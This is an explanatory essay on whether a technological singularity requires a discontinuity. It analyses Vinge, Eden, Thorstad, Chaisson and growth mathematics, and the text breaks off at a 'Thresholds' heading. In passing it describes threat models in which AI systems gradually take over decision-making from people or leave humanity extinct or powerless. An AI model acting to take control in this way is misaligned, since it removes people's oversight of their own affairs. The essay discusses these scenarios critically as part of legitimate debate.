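# Does a Post-Singularity World Have to Begin with a Discontinuity?

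## What is meant by a singularity and by a discontinuity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event or period in which technology, usually artificial intelligence (AI), transforms human civilization. Many definitions include a discontinuity, which is some kind of break between the time before and the time after. The question is whether a post-singularity world, the world after such a transformation, has to begin with a break or could also come about through continuous change.

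The answer depends largely on what "discontinuity" means, and writers on the singularity have used the word for several different things, often within one paragraph. Much of that variety comes from how the idea of a singularity developed.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" came into this subject through an obituary. After John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory and modern computing, died in 1957, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote a tribute to him. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs in their familiar form could not go on.

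The founding text is one sentence, in Ulam's words, about how things appeared, though later writers have often treated it as von Neumann's own forecast. The sentence links acceleration to the end of a familiar way of life and does not mention thinking machines.

The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defining it as a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, he wrote, provided that it was "docile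 enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

Good's argument suggests a possible cause of acceleration, since each machine designed in one round becomes a designer in the next. In this short form, it leaves open how large each improvement is and how long each round takes. Later writers usually add the assumption that machines would improve at a rising speed.

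Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" with machine intelligence. He first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints the central passage, in which Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will have reached a change that they can see into no better than into "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". This worried him partly as a novelist, because a story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep its world intelligible.

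Ten years later he gave the idea its best-known statement, in an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected people to have the means of creating superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers, large networks "waking up", close links between people and machines, or biology. He argued by analogy that animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, while humans can run trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected minds that ran such trials at far higher speeds to bring a change from the human past roughly as large as the difference between humans and other animals, and to create still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale".

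Later discussions keep returning to an image from the same essay, "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge wrote that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology might do, had begun to feel this wall. They had once placed their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now careful extrapolation led them to an unknowable future that would arrive soon. Vinge called the event a singularity because people would have to discard their old models when it arrived. Towards the end of the essay, he nevertheless guessed that the post-singularity world will have extremely high-bandwidth networks and that minds in it may copy and merge parts of themselves, so he did not treat the wall as completely opaque.

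Vinge also distinguished his view from that of von Neumann, who seemed to him to have had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In a 2001 interview, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction also quotes, he connected superhuman minds to the wall by arguing that if the "creative impetus" no longer comes from humans, the result is "in some sense unknowable" to them.

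### Eden's three-part definition

By the 2000s, "singularity" had several meanings. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted its users into three schools, which a page on the forum LessWrong summarises: accelerating change, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil; the event horizon, with Vinge; and the intelligence explosion, with Good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had also distinguished three meanings of the term. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reviews versions ranging from conceptual sketches to detailed models of economic growth.

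In *The Singularity Controversy*, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) offers a formula for what all careful accounts of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century have in common: singularity equals acceleration plus discontinuity plus superintelligence.

A superintelligence is a mind, artificial or enhanced human, that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Eden argues that an IQ test would be useless for measuring minds that are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the people who wrote it.

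Acceleration is growth that speeds up, but accounts differ over what is growing. Eden's examples include intelligence, computations per second per dollar, economic output, and the spacing of milestones in evolution. Accounts also differ over what "speeding up" means, and this difference matters more. An economy that starts at 100 units and doubles every fifteen years adds 100 units in the first fifteen years, 200 in the next fifteen and 400 in the fifteen after that. The absolute gain keeps rising, while the percentage rate stays at about 4.7 percent a year. If the doubling time then shrinks to ten years, the percentage rate also rises, to about 7.2 percent. The futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler made this stronger kind of claim in 1970, writing that output in advanced societies doubled every fifteen years and that the doubling times were shrinking. Eden's formula covers both kinds of acceleration.

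Eden uses "discontinuity" to mean a turning point in human history, and he cites von Neumann's remark as the canonical definition. The turning point may last a few hours, as in stories of a "hard" takeoff (takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it), or decades, like the slow "waves" into which Alvin Toffler divided history.

An earlier version of the formula had only two terms, acceleration and discontinuity. Eden, Moor and colleagues wrote in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), a collection of essays and rebuttals, that these "jointly offer necessary and sufficient conditions" for treating a manuscript as one about a technological singularity. In a footnote to the 2016 report, Eden explains that they left out superintelligence because they took it as implied. Some still use the older version, including the philosopher David Thorstad, who builds on it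 in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. It was originally a test for sorting texts, so an editor could apply it without deciding whether any singularity would happen, or what would have to happen first.

It is possible to accept two of the three parts without the third. Eden's example is the physicist Eric Chaisson, who, on Eden's reading, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but not discontinuity. Chaisson ranks galaxies, living things and machines on a single scale, the rate at which energy flows through each gram of them, and finds that this rate has risen faster and faster over cosmic history. He accepts superintelligence as the next step, but sees no reason to think that step "any more important than the past emergence of increasingly intricate complex systems".

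### The black-hole comparison

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having a finite value, as 1/x does at zero. Eden thinks writers on the singularity took the word from black holes instead, and the comparison has two parts.

At the centre of a black hole, according to the standard theory, quantities such as density and the curvature of space-time become infinite, which is to say that they stop meaning anything. Eden likens this to what superintelligence would do to measures of intelligence. Around the centre, at some distance from it, lies the event horizon. Nothing that crosses this boundary can get back out, light included, so an observer outside cannot see what happens within. Eden likens the horizon to the limit on what people can know in advance: they cannot understand or foresee events after a singularity, just as they cannot look into a black hole before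 crossing into it. (Vinge in 1983 had used the centre of the black hole for this purpose. Later writers mostly prefer the horizon.)

The horizon is also a point of no return, so Eden can use it to represent both a turning point in history, after which people's lives are different, and a limit on foresight. He writes of a discontinuity in both the "ontological and epistemological account of our existence", that is, in what there is and in what people can know about it. In support he quotes Sandberg's remark that a tiny increment in problem-solving ability and coordination was enough for humans to leave the other apes behind. That remark concerns how much changed, which is a separate matter from whether an observer at the time could have foreseen it, and the image of the horizon conflates the two.

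Eden also uses the word "discontinuity" in his account of superintelligence and acceleration. He suggests that a graph of average IQ might show "some form of radical discontinuity" if superintelligence emerged. People who draw acceleration as an upward curve often say that the curve, if projected forward, leads to a discontinuity. In both cases the discontinuity would be a break in a line on a chart, which is different from a turning point in history.

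### Four senses of discontinuity

It helps to give each of these things its own name.

A *jump* is a discontinuity in the strict sense. A quantity jumps when it goes from one level to another without passing through the values between, as a bank balance does when a paycheck takes it straight from 400 dollars to 2,400.

A *trend break* occurs when a quantity departs from the path one would extrapolate from its past. A child who has grown six centimetres a year since starting school may grow ten in a single year at puberty. This is a trend break but not a jump, because the child passes through every height in between. Unlike a jump, a trend break depends on the method of extrapolation. A quantity that doubles every year will depart almost at once from a straight line fitted to its past, but it shows no break to someone who expects doubling.

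A *historical break* is a change after which human affairs are organized differently, whatever the shape of the underlying curves. Mobile phones brought a small one, far smaller than anything von Neumann or Vinge had in mind. Ownership spread over many years, and by the end of that period people had largely stopped fixing an exact place and time before leaving home to meet a friend, though nobody could name the day that habit ended.

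A *prediction horizon* is a date beyond which no one can foresee anything useful about the world. Weather forecasts have a similar, more modest limit. A forecaster can say a good deal about tomorrow afternoon, but almost nothing about a particular afternoon three months from now beyond what anyone could tell from the calendar. The limit is in the forecaster's knowledge, and nothing unusual happens to the weather at that point.

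These terms make the older texts easier to compare. Ulam's sentence describes a historical break. Vinge derives both a historical break and a prediction horizon from superhuman intelligence. Good predicted that machines would leave people far behind, and his argument, as he gave it, is compatible with a break in all four senses but requires none of them. Eden defines "discontinuity" as a historical break, then uses the event horizon to link it to a prediction horizon. His remark about IQ graphs could describe a jump or a trend break.

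### Necessary and sufficient conditions

If a post-singularity world *has to* begin with a discontinuity, then the discontinuity is a necessary condition, something without which that world cannot occur. A sufficient condition is one that guarantees the result. Water and oxygen, for example, are necessary for human life (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*), but they are not sufficient to produce it. Shaffer, in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, gives an example of both kinds of condition: being an unmarried male is necessary for being a bachelor, and being a bachelor is sufficient for being an unmarried male. Being an unmarried male is not sufficient for being a bachelor, since a baby boy is an unmarried male and nobody would call him a bachelor.

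The claim that a discontinuity is necessary for a post-singularity world means that there can be no such world without a discontinuity first. Wars and financial crashes break trends without bringing on a singularity, but they do not count against the claim, because it does not require every discontinuity to lead to a singularity. A possible post-singularity world that no discontinuity preceded would refute it.

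Bachelors are unmarried by definition, whereas humans need oxygen because of how their bodies work, which somebody had to discover. A discontinuity could be necessary in either way. If the singularity is defined as including a discontinuity, as in Eden's formula, then the definition alone answers the question, and a world that reached superintelligence without a break would not count as post-singularity, however strange it was to live in. If a writer defines the singularity by its outcome, a transformed civilization, then whether that outcome needs a break depends on how such a transformation could happen, and the answer may not be the same for a jump as for a trend break or a prediction horizon.

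## The argument that without a break the world would stay as it is

Someone who defines the singularity by its outcome, a transformed civilization, needs a reason to believe that only a break could produce it. One reason is that without a break, the future would be just a richer and cleverer version of the present. If every trend continued, people would get faster computers, cheaper goods, better medicine and eventually machines that think better than anyone alive, but nobody would need the word "singularity" to describe the result.

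### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument looks like this. It is a reconstruction, and none of the writers discussed below puts it forward in this form.

1. If there is no discontinuity, present trends continue.
2. If present trends continue, the future is more of the same.
3. So without a discontinuity the world stays much like today's, even with superintelligence in it.
4. A post-singularity world is not much like today's.
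5. So a post-singularity world has to begin with a discontinuity.

Steps 3 and 5 follow from the others if each term keeps the same meaning throughout. Step 4 is hard to dispute, because nobody uses "post-singularity world" to mean a world much like today's. The argument therefore depends on step 1, that trends continue unless something breaks them, and step 2, that continuing trends bring more of the same.

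*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) comes close to both claims. It contrasts a "normal science" path, on which AI might resemble electricity or computing, with a "transformative rupture", and proposes using forecastability to tell them apart. If simple models that relate AI performance to scale keep making good predictions, AI remains on the normal path. Abrupt failures of those models across many domains would favour the singularity view. The paper thus pairs "predictable" with "normal", and the argument depends on that pairing, though the paper does not claim that superintelligence would leave the world unchanged. Electricity is an odd example of normality, because it rearranged factories, homes and the hours people keep, even though it spread steadily over decades.

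### Testing each sense of discontinuity

If "discontinuity" means a jump, step 1 fails, because a trend can break without a jump, as a child's growth does at puberty. Step 2 has a deeper problem, because "more of the same" growth each year can still change what a place is like to live in. A village of 2,000 people that grows by 3 percent a year has about 38,000 a century later. The growth rate never changed, but the village has become a town with a hospital and a sewage works, where most residents don't know one another.

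Machine intelligence could follow a similar course, only faster. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, describes a feedback loop in which each advance in AI makes the next one easier and so quicker. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, but if growth became fast enough soon enough, it would be "much like a discontinuity from our perspective". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that even extraordinarily fast growth need not contain a singularity in the mathematical sense.

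Whether a chart shows a jump also depends on its horizontal axis. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on how smoothly AI will progress, gives the example of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, two programs that learned to play the board game Go better than any person. The jump in ability is much less pronounced when plotted against something like "learning effort spent" instead of time. People have good reason to care more about the chart plotted against time, since that is how they experience change. But then they care about how quickly the change comes, and a steep, continuous rise would be just as disruptive as a jump.

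If "discontinuity" means a trend break, step 1 is trivially true, because a trend that does not break continues. The argument then depends entirely on step 2, which is still false as a general rule, as the example of the growing village shows.

Some trends also cannot continue. In *The singularity as a phase transition*, Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) examined six long-run trends in how fast or how cheaply machines store, transmit and process information, and concluded that all six had risen faster than exponentially. One of the simplest curves that fits such data is a hyperbola, whose formula reaches infinity at a finite date. No physical quantity can do that, so they take the date as a sign that some other pattern of growth has to replace the present one before then. Nobody can sensibly ask what the world would be like if such a trend never broke.

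The break that the mathematics guarantees could just as well be a slowdown, so it does not rescue the claim that a singularity needs a break. Nagy and colleagues give the example of world population, which followed a hyperbola so closely that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that the curve would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They did not claim that the population itself would become infinite. Fertility fell, and growth slowed long before that date, which has now passed. This break made the future less explosive than the trend had implied.

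Without a prediction horizon, people can foresee something about the future, but that future need not resemble the present. For example, astronomers expect the sun to swell into a red giant and the earth to be very different when it does.

The argument works for the remaining kind of break, the historical one, but too easily. The claim that human affairs would keep roughly their present organization without such a break is nearly true by definition. (It isn't entirely so, because a world could keep its institutions and still differ from today's in other ways that matter, such as its climate.) Anyone who accepts the claim has accepted only that a world organized differently from ours must have become different at some point. The claim doesn't imply anything about the shape of any curve or how long the change took.

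The argument is most persuasive when the reader doesn't separate these meanings. Steps 1 and 2 make the reader think of a line on a chart that continues on its course, but by step 5 the reader is thinking of a turning point in history, which does seem necessary. If the word refers to the chart throughout, step 2 is a substantive claim that could easily be false. The conclusion is safe if the word refers to history throughout, but it then gives no reason to expect a leap in AI.

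People in the field have known about the ambiguity for some time. In questions set for a conference on computing and philosophy, Eden (2010) asked whether the singularity is a discontinuity comparable to a phase transition, such as water turning to ice, or a process comparable to one of Toffler's waves. He also asked whether "singularity" was an appropriate term.

### Differences of amount and differences of kind

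A defender of the argument can appeal to a general principle instead of charts, namely that a difference in amount cannot by itself produce a difference in kind. On this view, smooth progress only adds to what already exists, so more calculation, discoveries and output would leave today's world the same except in quantity. Human affairs can take a new form only if something arrives that is not simply more of what was there before, and its arrival is the break.

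The recent history of computing gives this principle some support. *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Thorstad's paper, reports that the number of transistors on a circuit rose 33-million-fold in fifty years. Thorstad uses the figure to argue that intelligence does not grow in proportion to hardware, since it is hard to believe that computers are 33 million times more intelligent than they were. But the figure also supports the principle, because few trends have run so far, and people went on working for wages, raising children and electing governments throughout.

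As a general rule, though, the principle is false. A series of steps can change what kind of thing something is even if no single step does, and to infer otherwise is an ancient fallacy. A steady flame heats a pan of water from 20 degrees to 90 with little visible change, and soon afterwards the water turns to steam. A village can grow into a town without any change as sudden as boiling. No single newcomer makes it a town, just as no single grain turns a scattering of sand into a heap.

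The same thing could happen to control over human affairs. Suppose people make 90 percent of the important decisions in firms, courts and governments, AI systems make the rest, and the human share falls by two percentage points a year. After forty years, people make 10 percent. Each year differs little from the one before, and an analyst could have predicted the result by extending the trend. Yet people now live in a society that AI systems mostly run, which is a historical break by any reasonable standard.

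Several writers have proposed scenarios roughly like this. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) surveys them under the name "gradual disempowerment". In these scenarios, AI improves without interruption and people lose control little by little, with no sudden seizure of power. In one version, people hand decision-making over to AI systems that end up orchestrating society, and nobody ever challenges them. The paper criticizes such accounts and examines two in detail. One, by Kasirzadeh, ends with a break, because slowly accumulating harms converge and set off an irreversible collapse. The other has no such break.

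A scenario without a break can count against this argument even if it is unlikely or unpleasant. As *Continuity Assumptions* puts it, "Continuity does not imply safety." If the claim is that the very idea of a transformed world includes a break in some trend, one coherent scenario without a break is enough to refute it. If the claim is that such a world could not come about in practice, the scenario must also be consistent with what people know about economies and institutions.

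*From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026), a report on how AI might develop from human level to superintelligence, raises another possibility, that progress might continue to accelerate over the coming years. If it does, the idea of a single transformative step set off by human-level AI could be inaccurate, and "a series of transformative societal changes" across many areas of science and technology might be a better description. A civilization could change in kind several times in this way without any one date dividing before from after.

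Defenders of this argument can still fairly ask for an explanation, because growth in quantity does not always produce a change in kind. Growth in the number of transistors, for example, seems to have left most of life unchanged so far. Anyone who expects smooth progress to transform civilization should be able to name the threshold it would cross and explain why bottlenecks elsewhere (slow steps that limit the whole process) would not offset the gain.

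### Thorstad and the event horizon

Thorstad doubts that AI will reach such a threshold, but he is fairly specific about where it would lie. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he assumes that a singularity hypothesis has three components: a quantity, the claim that this quantity will undergo accelerated growth, and the claim that the growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. His quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents. After the discontinuity, human fate depends largely on how people interact with those agents. People may live on as digital copies of themselves if all goes well, but machines can make humanity extinct, impotent or irrelevant if it goes badly.

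Thorstad takes the necessary increase in intelligence from the advocates of the idea, and it is large. Loosemore and Goertzel require a general intelligence 100 to 1,000 times the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Reaching such levels would require growth that is very fast or lasts a long time. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20, and Thorstad notes that most authors have even faster growth in mind.

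In this account, growth that goes on for long enough ends by causing a break in history. That break is the discontinuity, and the growth curve can be smooth all the way to it. Thorstad's definition therefore includes a discontinuity but still contradicts the numbered argument, if that argument is about jumps. He is sceptical instead because he sees no good reason to expect the growth to go on for long enough.

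In the comments under *Summary*, a reader asked Thorstad why the growth had to be "sustained" when a few days of an intelligence explosion seemed enough for a singularity. Thorstad replied that the requirement comes from the discontinuity. Acceleration that soon fades gives "something like population growth from 1800-2000", which he found impressive but not comparable to falling past a black hole's horizon. He added that anyone who dropped the requirement would have to posit at least one sudden leap towards superintelligence instead. That would be harder to defend, and it would abandon the appeal to recursive self-improvement (machines that design better machines) on which the hypothesis traditionally rests.

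For the comparison, the paper notes that world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, at an exponential or even hyperbolic rate, and that demographers at the United Nations now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This is a good example of acceleration that did not last, but it would be a poor example of a world that stayed as it was, and Thorstad does not offer it as one. In fact, his standard is so high that the two centuries that took much of humanity from farm villages to electrically lit cities do not meet it, at least judged by population alone.

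The reader was not satisfied, and argued that the discontinuity arises because humans are no longer the smartest agents in the world and no longer control their own fate. If machine intelligence passed the human level and then grew exponentially for another 200 years, the reader asked, would humanity not have crossed an event horizon? If not, where on that curve would Thorstad place the crossing?

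An exponential curve has no special point, because rescaling the axis makes any stretch of it look like any other. A horizon therefore has to come from comparing the curve with something outside it, such as what people can do. A girl who grows steadily becomes taller than her mother on some particular day. Her rank changes abruptly, but her growth chart shows nothing unusual for that day. Whether a change in rank matters depends on what comes with it, which is very little in a family but control over the future in the reader's scenario.

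Writers therefore place the horizon where they think control passes. Thorstad puts it orders of magnitude above human ability, while his questioner puts it much nearer the human level. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) treats it as a metaphor for the moment when a system becomes able to improve itself autonomously, and quotes two executives who thought that moment had already come. Elon Musk said in February 2025 that "we are on the event horizon", and Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that June that "we are past" it.

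Most people noticed no event horizon in the spring of 2025, but that alone does not prove Altman wrong. According to the standard theory, someone falling into a very large black hole would feel nothing unusual while crossing the horizon, but could never get back out. If the comparison holds that far, people could pass a point of no return without a break in any trend, and might recognize it only in retrospect.

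Some recent work leaves out the discontinuity. *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author, describes the singularity hypothesis as the claim that a period of rapid technological progress will follow once AI systems can contribute to AI research. It distinguishes a weak version from a strong one, and calls the weak version "nearly as worrisome" from an AI safety perspective and considerably easier to defend.

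Thorstad objects to weakened versions of the singularity claim. In October 2025 he told the podcast host Jacob Haimes, in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, that until very recently everybody had agreed on accelerating growth and a discontinuity. People may predict that AI will improve without accelerating, or without getting orders of magnitude beyond humans, but in his view that is "an entirely different claim". He has a reasonable case about what "singularity" used to mean, and he is right that evidence for modest growth is not evidence for explosive growth. But if the more modest development would transform civilization anyway, the transformation does not require explosive growth, whatever people call the result.

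### Chaisson's long view

Another test is whether the next step still stands out on a chart of the whole history of the universe. Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, makes this comparison using energy rate density, the flow of energy per unit of mass, as an indicator of complexity. The sun is very bright, but it is so massive that far less energy passes through each kilogram of it than through a kilogram of leaf or brain. The table gives some of his estimates, converted from ergs per second per gram to watts per kilogram.

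| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way galaxy | 0.00001 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Hunter-gatherer society, 300,000 years ago | 3 |
| Farming society, 10,000 years ago | 10 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Daimler petrol engine, 1899 | 22 |
| Laptop computer | 28 |
| Early industrial society | 50 |
| Society in the most developed countries | 200 |
| Boeing 747 | 2,700 |

Over nearly 14 billion years the figures rise roughly exponentially, and human culture accounts for the steepest part of the curve. Society and machines taken together rise faster than exponentially, though each on its own might be slowing. Chaisson considers the basic differences between galaxies, organisms and societies to be of degree, not of kind. He calls any major milestone in this history a "singularity", including the first stars, the origin of life, multicellular organisms and language. He considers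 the technological singularity real and near, but "neither more nor less significant" than many of these.

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) likewise presents the technological singularity as a continuation of a rise in complexity that has been accelerating since evolution began, not an entirely new dynamic. The paper still distinguishes advanced AI from all other technologies, because AI could drive scientific discovery and technological development autonomously.

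Chaisson considers the coming singularity no more important than earlier steps, but those steps include the origin of life, which greatly changed the planet. His view therefore does not support the numbered argument that without a break the world would stay much as it is. He writes that the singularity "may be central (and even threatening)" to beings on Earth. It seems inevitable to him that new forms of complexity will supplant humanity as the most complex system known, just as people took precedence over plants and reptiles. He leaves open whether people will merge with their machines, give way to them or learn to live beside them.

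So Chaisson denies that the event is unique, but this doesn't mean he thinks it would change nothing. Eden reads him as rejecting discontinuity, which is correct if the word means a break unlike any before it. If it means a historical break, Chaisson seems to think that there have been several and that another is coming. He estimates that energy rate density rose almost seventyfold between the hunter-gatherers and the most developed countries of today. He draws this rise as a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, even though a city like Tokyo differs from a hunter-gatherer camp in more than scale.

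Theodore Modis, a specialist in growth curves whose reply appears with the chapter, calls the measure the best attempt he has seen to quantify complexity. But he objects that no one will accept that riding a bicycle is ten times more complex than playing the violin (Chaisson's figures make it four times), or that a jet engine is a thousand times more complex than a mammal. Modis also thinks the exponential trends are the early parts of S-shaped curves, and he expects a slowdown soon.

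A more serious difficulty is that energy rate density may not track intelligence. By Chaisson's numbers, more energy passed through each kilogram of a Daimler engine in 1899 than passes through a kilogram of human brain, so machines had already overtaken the brain on this scale by then. A superintelligence that ran on efficient chips might rank below a simple machine such as a lawnmower. Chaisson says that he is measuring complexity and not necessarily intelligence, which answers the objection to the measure itself. But a smooth curve of energy rate density is then weak evidence that superintelligence would be just another step, because its arrival might not show up on the curve at all.

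## What the mathematics of growth shows about change without a break

A smooth curve can be nearly flat or nearly vertical, and one short equation covers most of the shapes in between. The philosopher Toby Ord starts from it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If A is some measure of an AI system's ability, then

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A grows, k is a constant, and p determines how strongly A's current level affects that rate.

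If p is 0, A grows linearly, by the same amount every year. If p is 1, A grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. If p is even slightly above 1, A grows hyperbolically, which means that the percentage rate rises as A rises and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. None of these curves contains a jump before that date, because a quantity that moves at a finite speed passes through every value on its way.

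By Thorstad's figures, a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year and 20 years with a doubling every two years. Growth is exponential in both cases. Compounding 2 percent a year for 349 years multiplies the starting level by about 1,000, and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. Linear growth that added 2 percent of the starting level each year would need almost 50,000 years.

### An exponential looks the same from every point

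An exponential curve has no "knee" at which growth turns explosive. The blog post *Singularity is near* (2005) raises this objection to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote that exponential growth is almost unnoticeable at first and explosive beyond the "knee of the curve". The curve appears to bend near the right-hand edge of the chart whatever the scale, so the bend always seems to have happened recently.

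A quantity that doubles every d years follows x(t) = x0 × 2^(t/d), where x0 is the level at the start. If we start measuring fifty years later, the formula is the same except that x0 is larger, and the two charts are identical apart from the numbers on the axes.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly took this thought further in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his website The Technium. Kelly argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn one of Kurzweil's charts in 1800, it would have shown the singularity arriving in 1800. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that the singularity metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, not to a point of infinity. This moves the argument away from the shape of the curve, which is probably wise, since an exponential never reaches infinity.

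The computer scientist Ed Felten makes a similar case in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He points out that a bank account paying 1 percent a year grows exponentially but doesn't make anyone suddenly rich. In his next post, he adds that computing power has improved about ten-billion-fold without fundamentally changing human existence. His explanation is that people don't value computing for its own sake and find it hard to turn into things they do value, such as health.

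These critics are right that no point on the curve is special in itself. But a point can be special in comparison with something else, as with the girl who outgrows her mother. Suppose that 10 million AI systems can each do the work of one person, and that their number doubles every year. Within ten years they outnumber people, even though the curve looks the same in the tenth year as in the first.

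Kelly also expects the world to change, through what this report calls a historical break without a jump. He compares the coming change to the origin of language, which he thinks developed so smoothly that the people acquiring it did not notice. He predicts that life over the next hundred years will seem ordinary to those living through it, while faster progress hides the real change, "a change in the rules of the game".

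### Hyperbolic growth

The simplest formula for hyperbolic growth is

x(t) = x0 / (1 − t/T)

where T is the date at which the bottom of the fraction reaches zero. If T is 18 months, the numbers look like this:

| Months from start | Multiple of starting level | Growth rate at that moment, percent per month | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.6 | 18 months |
| 9 | 2 | 11 | 9 months |
| 16.2 | 10 | 56 | 1.8 months |
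| 17.82 | 100 | 556 | 5 days |
| 17.982 | 1,000 | 5,556 | 13 hours |

Each doubling takes half of the time that remains. Even so, the table contains no break, because the quantity passes through every value. A forecaster who knew the formula could have filled in all the rows on the first day. One who assumed exponential growth at the opening rate would expect the quantity to be less than 2.5 times its starting level at 16.2 months. It would actually be ten times the starting level, which that forecaster would see as a very large trend break.

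In Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion, intelligence also reaches infinity at 18 months but follows a somewhat different curve. Thorstad reports that it doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months.

In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published one reason to expect growth of this kind. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AI systems then take over the research. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of research takes one year, the next takes six months, and the total amount of research becomes infinite after four years. Hutter (2012) observes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that, if the argument is valid, Moore's law (the steady doubling of what computer hardware can do) in a sense implies its own breakdown, through a huge acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually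 expect. The trend breaks only in calendar time, because each doubling still takes two years of the AI researchers' own time.

Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent a true infinity. But today's computers are so far from the physical limits that, in his view, a planet converted into the best possible computer would still be a reasonable approximation to infinity. Similarly, on a smaller scale, a process that followed the table and stopped after growing a thousandfold would never come near infinity, but the formula would have been accurate for all but the last 13 hours.

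An infinity on a chart can also mean very little. Ord gives the example of an AI system's average time between failures, which becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes. The same system's percentage of correct answers only rises to 100.

The choice of measure matters for slower growth too. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that exponential growth in intelligence is merely linear when measured on a logarithmic scale. A logarithmic scale cannot make hyperbolic growth linear, because when a quantity goes to infinity at a finite date, its logarithm does too.

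### The population formula of 1960

Felten also wrote that almost nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially. In a comment under his post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that world population once grew by 0.001 percent a year, then by 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had put that pattern into a formula in 1960:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

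N is the number of people and t is the year. Since the exponent is almost 1, this is nearly the same curve as in the table, with 13 November 2026 in place of the end of the eighteenth month. The three researchers, at the University of Illinois, fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of about 7 percent. They suggested that people who can communicate act as one team against nature, so a larger population copes better and grows faster. They calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years.

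Von Foerster meant the date as a warning, according to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, which covered the article when it came out. He wanted a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady, for example through heavy taxes on families with more than two children.

For decades the formula, if anything, underestimated world population. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. According to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the divergence between the formula and the actual population to around 2000, when the formula gives 6.9 billion people and the world had a little over 6 billion.

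The growth rate had turned much earlier and has fallen since the 1960s, as the Albanian fact-checkers at Faktoje (2024) point out. But the formula required growth of 2 percent a year by 1977 and 3 percent by 1994. The break therefore appeared in the growth rate decades before it appeared in the total, and someone who watched only the total could have kept believing in the hyperbola until the end of the century.

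The formula gives about 205 billion people for 1 January 2026, while the world now has a little over 8 billion. The world stayed fairly ordinary because the trend broke, and it would have become unrecognizable if the trend had continued. This is a counterexample to the view that continuing trends can only bring more of the same.

The episode also shows that a hyperbola can fit two thousand years of data closely and still leave its end date uncertain by most of a century. *End of the world in 2026?* notes that a version with a doomsday around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well.

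### Thresholds

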